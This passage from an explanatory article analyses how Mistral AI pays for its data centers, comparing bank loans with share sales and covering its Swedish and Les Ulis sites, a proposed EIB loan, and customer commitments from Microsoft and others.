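Mistral probably also spent some of its shareholders' money on the GPUs. If the banks covered 75% of the cost, Mistral added about €241 million. Paying for the whole project with new shares would then have given the buyers 7.6% of the company at the September 2025 valuation.

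The cost of a loan is easier to predict than the cost of selling shares. Interest on a five-year loan at 8% would come to about €182 million. New shareholders receive no interest, but they share in any rise in the company's value. According to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026), Mistral's existing shares gained about 54% between the share sales of September 2025 and September 2026. If Mistral had sold €722 million of shares at the earlier price, the buyers would have gained about €390 million by the later sale, more than twice the interest on the loan, at the other shareholders' expense.

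The banks and Mistral did not know in March that the shares would rise so much. Over five years, borrowing at 8% costs existing shareholders less than selling shares if the shares gain more than 8% a year, or about 47% in total. If the shares had lost half their value, investors who had bought new shares would have borne part of the loss, whereas Mistral would still have owed the full debt.

At 8% over five years, Mistral would also owe the banks about €181 million a year, whether or not it made a profit. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* called the loan a risk for Mistral and the banks because the company was unlikely to be profitable soon. Limited recourse reduces the parent company's risk by an unknown amount.

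Lenders and shareholders also get different kinds of control. Banks that lend to a project usually restrict how it can spend its cash, sell its equipment and take on more debt. These restrictions end when the borrower repays the loan. Investors who buy shares in a private company often get a board seat or a veto over major decisions, and may keep those rights for as long as they own the shares.

### Why does equipment suit debt better than research?

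A lender earns only the agreed interest, however well the borrower does, so it cares mainly about whether it will be repaid. Shareholders can accept a high chance of failure in return for a small chance of a very large gain.

Suppose a research project costs €100 million and has a one-in-five chance of producing a model worth €1 billion, and otherwise produces nothing. The project is worth €200 million on average, so shareholders have good reason to pay for it. A bank that lent the €100 million for a year at 8% would get €108 million back one time in five, or about €22 million on average. It would have to charge 400% interest to break even.

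A loan for a GPU cluster with a committed customer is much more likely to be repaid. If the chance of full repayment were 95%, and the bank recovered half its money otherwise, it could expect about €105 million back on the same loan. The machines also have some resale value, unlike a failed experiment. A bank would gain little by seizing an open-weight model, since anyone can already download it.

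The division is less clear at Mistral, which uses some of its GPUs for its own research. Still, borrowing for equipment leaves Mistral more of its own money for salaries and experiments, which banks would not finance on similar terms.

### Did Mistral plan to borrow all along?

Mistral was looking for loans at least eight months before it announced one. In July 2025 it was in talks to raise up to $1 billion in equity from MGX and hundreds of millions of euros in debt from Bpifrance and other French lenders, according to BeBeez's *France’s Mistral seeks $1bn equity and debt financing* (2025), which cited Bloomberg. The money was for its GPU service.

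ASML led the next share sale instead of MGX, and Mistral did not secure the loan until March. But Mistral had evidently planned from the start to both sell shares and borrow. The talks are further evidence that it did not borrow in a hurry to replace Fluidstack, the partner that reportedly left the project in March.

Nor did Mistral borrow because investors had lost interest in its shares. Orrick (2026), a law firm that has advised Mistral since its founding, listed the company's share sales:

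| Date | Amount |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million |
| June 2024 | €600 million |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion |

Mistral had raised €2.79 billion by selling shares before the loan, which added about a quarter to that total. Other data center companies are also borrowing for single projects. In *CFO interview*, Morgan and the finance chief of the data center company Pure DC discussed how lending was shifting from whole companies to projects, and how American financing structures were moving into Europe.

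### Who is paying for Sweden and Les Ulis?

Mistral announced its Swedish project in February 2026, the month before the loan. According to BeBeez, Mistral will lease capacity in Borlänge from EcoDataCenter, a Swedish colocation company. Datacenter Forum (2026) reported that the two companies described the project as a €1.2 billion investment in data centers, computing capacity and AI services. They did not make clear how much each would pay.

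The site will start with 23 MW of computing, according to heise's *European AI Autonomy*. If the €1.2 billion is for that first stage, that is about $62 million per megawatt. Mensch has put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt, according to The Next Web, so the €1.2 billion would be enough to cover the GPUs as well as the building. EcoDataCenter might pay for the building and Mistral for the machines, as at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but neither company has said so.

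The second new site is at Les Ulis, in the same département as Bruyères-le-Châtel. W.Media reported that Mistral announced the 10 MW inference data center in May and planned to have it fully running in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether Mistral met that date. In early September, *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (Mealha, 2026) mentioned one facility running outside Paris and another under construction in Sweden, but not Les Ulis.

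Both sites belong to a €4 billion program in France and Sweden. W.Media listed the March loan as part of the program's financing, but the lawyers who worked on the loan tied it only to Bruyères-le-Châtel. Mistral has not announced a loan for either of the other two sites.

Together, the three sites would have 77 MW if the 44 MW is all at Bruyères-le-Châtel, which is 123 MW short of Mistral's target of 200 MW by the end of 2027. At Mensch's estimate, the missing capacity would cost about €5.3 billion. The €4 billion program would pay for about 92 MW in total, or perhaps 115 MW if other companies paid for the buildings, so Mistral needs more money even for its 2027 target.

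### Has the European Investment Bank agreed to lend?

The largest loan under discussion is €1 billion from the EIB for Mistral's GPUs in France and Sweden, part of a project costing about €3 billion in total. The EIB began appraising the proposal on 18 May 2026 and published it on 2 July. As of early December, neither the EIB nor Mistral appears to have announced an approval or a signed loan.

Appraisal is an early stage. The EIB examines the project and negotiates with the borrower, and its board must approve the loan before anyone signs it. Until then, the published amounts are only indicative, so the €1 billion does not yet count as money Mistral has raised.

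Even if the EIB lends the full amount, Mistral will have to find the other €2 billion. If the EIB and commercial banks together covered 75% of the project, the commercial banks would lend €1.25 billion, much more than the March loan, and Mistral would provide €750 million. The EIB's participation might make it easier to recruit the commercial banks, because they would be lending alongside a large public bank that had examined the project.

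At $50 million per megawatt, €3 billion would pay for about 69 MW, so the project is much bigger than the first stage in Sweden. The EIB has not named the sites, and some of the money might go to equipment at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

### How can customers' commitments support new loans?

How much lenders will offer depends heavily on how much income is under contract. Suppose a customer must pay Mistral $500 million a year for five years and running the GPUs costs $155 million a year, leaving $345 million. If lenders want that remainder to be at least 1.4 times the yearly loan payments, Mistral could pay them up to $246 million a year, which would repay a loan of about $1 billion over five years at 6.5% interest.

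If only half of the $500 million were under contract and the lenders ignored the rest, they would count on $95 million a year after running costs and lend about $280 million. Halving the contracted income cuts the loan by almost three-quarters because the running costs stay the same.

Mistral's multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft could provide this kind of income. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced in July that Microsoft would use part of Mistral's expanded GPU capacity in Europe. Deccan Chronicle noted that the companies did not disclose the agreement's exact value or the amount of computing power.

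Press reports describe Microsoft's role differently from the companies' joint statement, which presents Microsoft mainly as a customer. Stanciuc wrote that Microsoft would "fund" Mistral's growing number of GPUs, which suggests that Microsoft is paying for them in advance. If so, Mistral needs to borrow less. If Microsoft instead pays monthly as it uses the GPUs, Mistral has to buy them first, probably with a loan backed by the contract.

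Stanciuc linked Microsoft's choice not to take new shares to the European Union's earlier antitrust scrutiny of its relationship with Mistral. Microsoft has committed billions of dollars without reducing the stakes of Mistral's shareholders. In return, Mistral has to deliver GPU capacity, and it could lose the income if it delivers late.

Three weeks later, Mistral announced European Compute Units, which are advance purchases of capacity that could also support loans. Mistral AI (2026) described the first five customers, including ASML and Caisse des Dépôts, as an anchor group whose combined demand could support infrastructure "at a scale no participant could secure alone". The company said their commitments would help determine what it builds and where.

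The Next Web called the units a "demand signal" that Mistral could finance against. The units have five-year terms with no early exit, which should appeal to lenders. But a customer that cannot cancel may still be able to withhold payment if Mistral has not built the capacity, so lenders would want to know the delivery dates and what happens if Mistral misses them.

Customers can also spend the units on any product in Mistral's computing service, which complicates a loan for one cluster. If a customer moved its spending from GPUs in Sweden to a service running in France, the Swedish project could lose income even if Mistral's total sales stayed the same. A lender to the Swedish project would probably ask Mistral to reserve some of the income for that project. Mistral has not announced any loan backed by the units or by the Microsoft agreement.

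Neither announcement mentions the March loan or Bruyères-le-Châtel, but both commitments could help the seven banks by strengthening Mistral. If Mistral borrows to build the new capacity, though, the new lenders will probably have first claim on what Microsoft and the other customers pay for it.

### Has debt replaced equity?

Mistral announced its €3 billion share sale on 8 September 2026. Samsung Electronics led it with existing shareholder PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund. The European Commission set up that fund, worth about €5 billion, so that large technology companies would not have to look outside Europe for money, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Luxembourg, the investment firm Advent and funds managed by BlackRock also became shareholders. Mistral AI listed Bpifrance and BNP Paribas, two of the seven lenders, among the existing investors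 that took part.

The valuation of just over €21 billion includes the new money. FW.MEDIA calculated that if all the shares were new, the investors received slightly less than 14.3% of the company, and Mistral was worth a little over €18 billion before the sale. Mistral has not said whether existing shareholders also sold shares. If they did, part of the €3 billion went to them instead of to Mistral.

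Mistral plans to use the money for research, computing capacity and sales. Mensch told reporters that Mistral would eventually "fully rely on capacity that we are building ourselves". Mealha also quoted him as saying that the compute Mistral owns would "grow around 100% in the next five years". He probably meant that Mistral would own around 100% of the compute it uses, because 100% growth would only double its capacity, leaving it well short of its 200 MW target for 2027.

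Mistral raised four times as much from shareholders in September as it had borrowed in March, so it has not replaced equity with debt. The share sale should make further borrowing easier, because lenders want the owner to put in money that absorbs the first losses. If Mistral spent €1 billion of the new money on equipment, it could buy about 23 MW of capacity without loans, or about 92 MW if lenders covered 75% of the cost.

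As Mistral's plans grow, it needs more money from both loans and share sales. Mensch estimates that a gigawatt of capacity, Mistral's target for 2030, would cost about €43 billion. If Mistral raised all of that by selling shares at a valuation of €21 billion, the new investors would own about two-thirds of the company. If lenders provided three-quarters of the money, the new investors would own about a third. A higher valuation or advance payments from customers would reduce the new investors' stake in either case.

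Lenders may not be willing to provide that much. In October 2026, Volta was seeking $5 billion in debt for an AI project in Norway backed by Anthropic, and DiMauro and Hoffman reported that the terms included high interest rates and a provision tied to its credit rating. If banks covered only half the cost of Mistral's gigawatt, new investors would own about 51% of the company at the September valuation.
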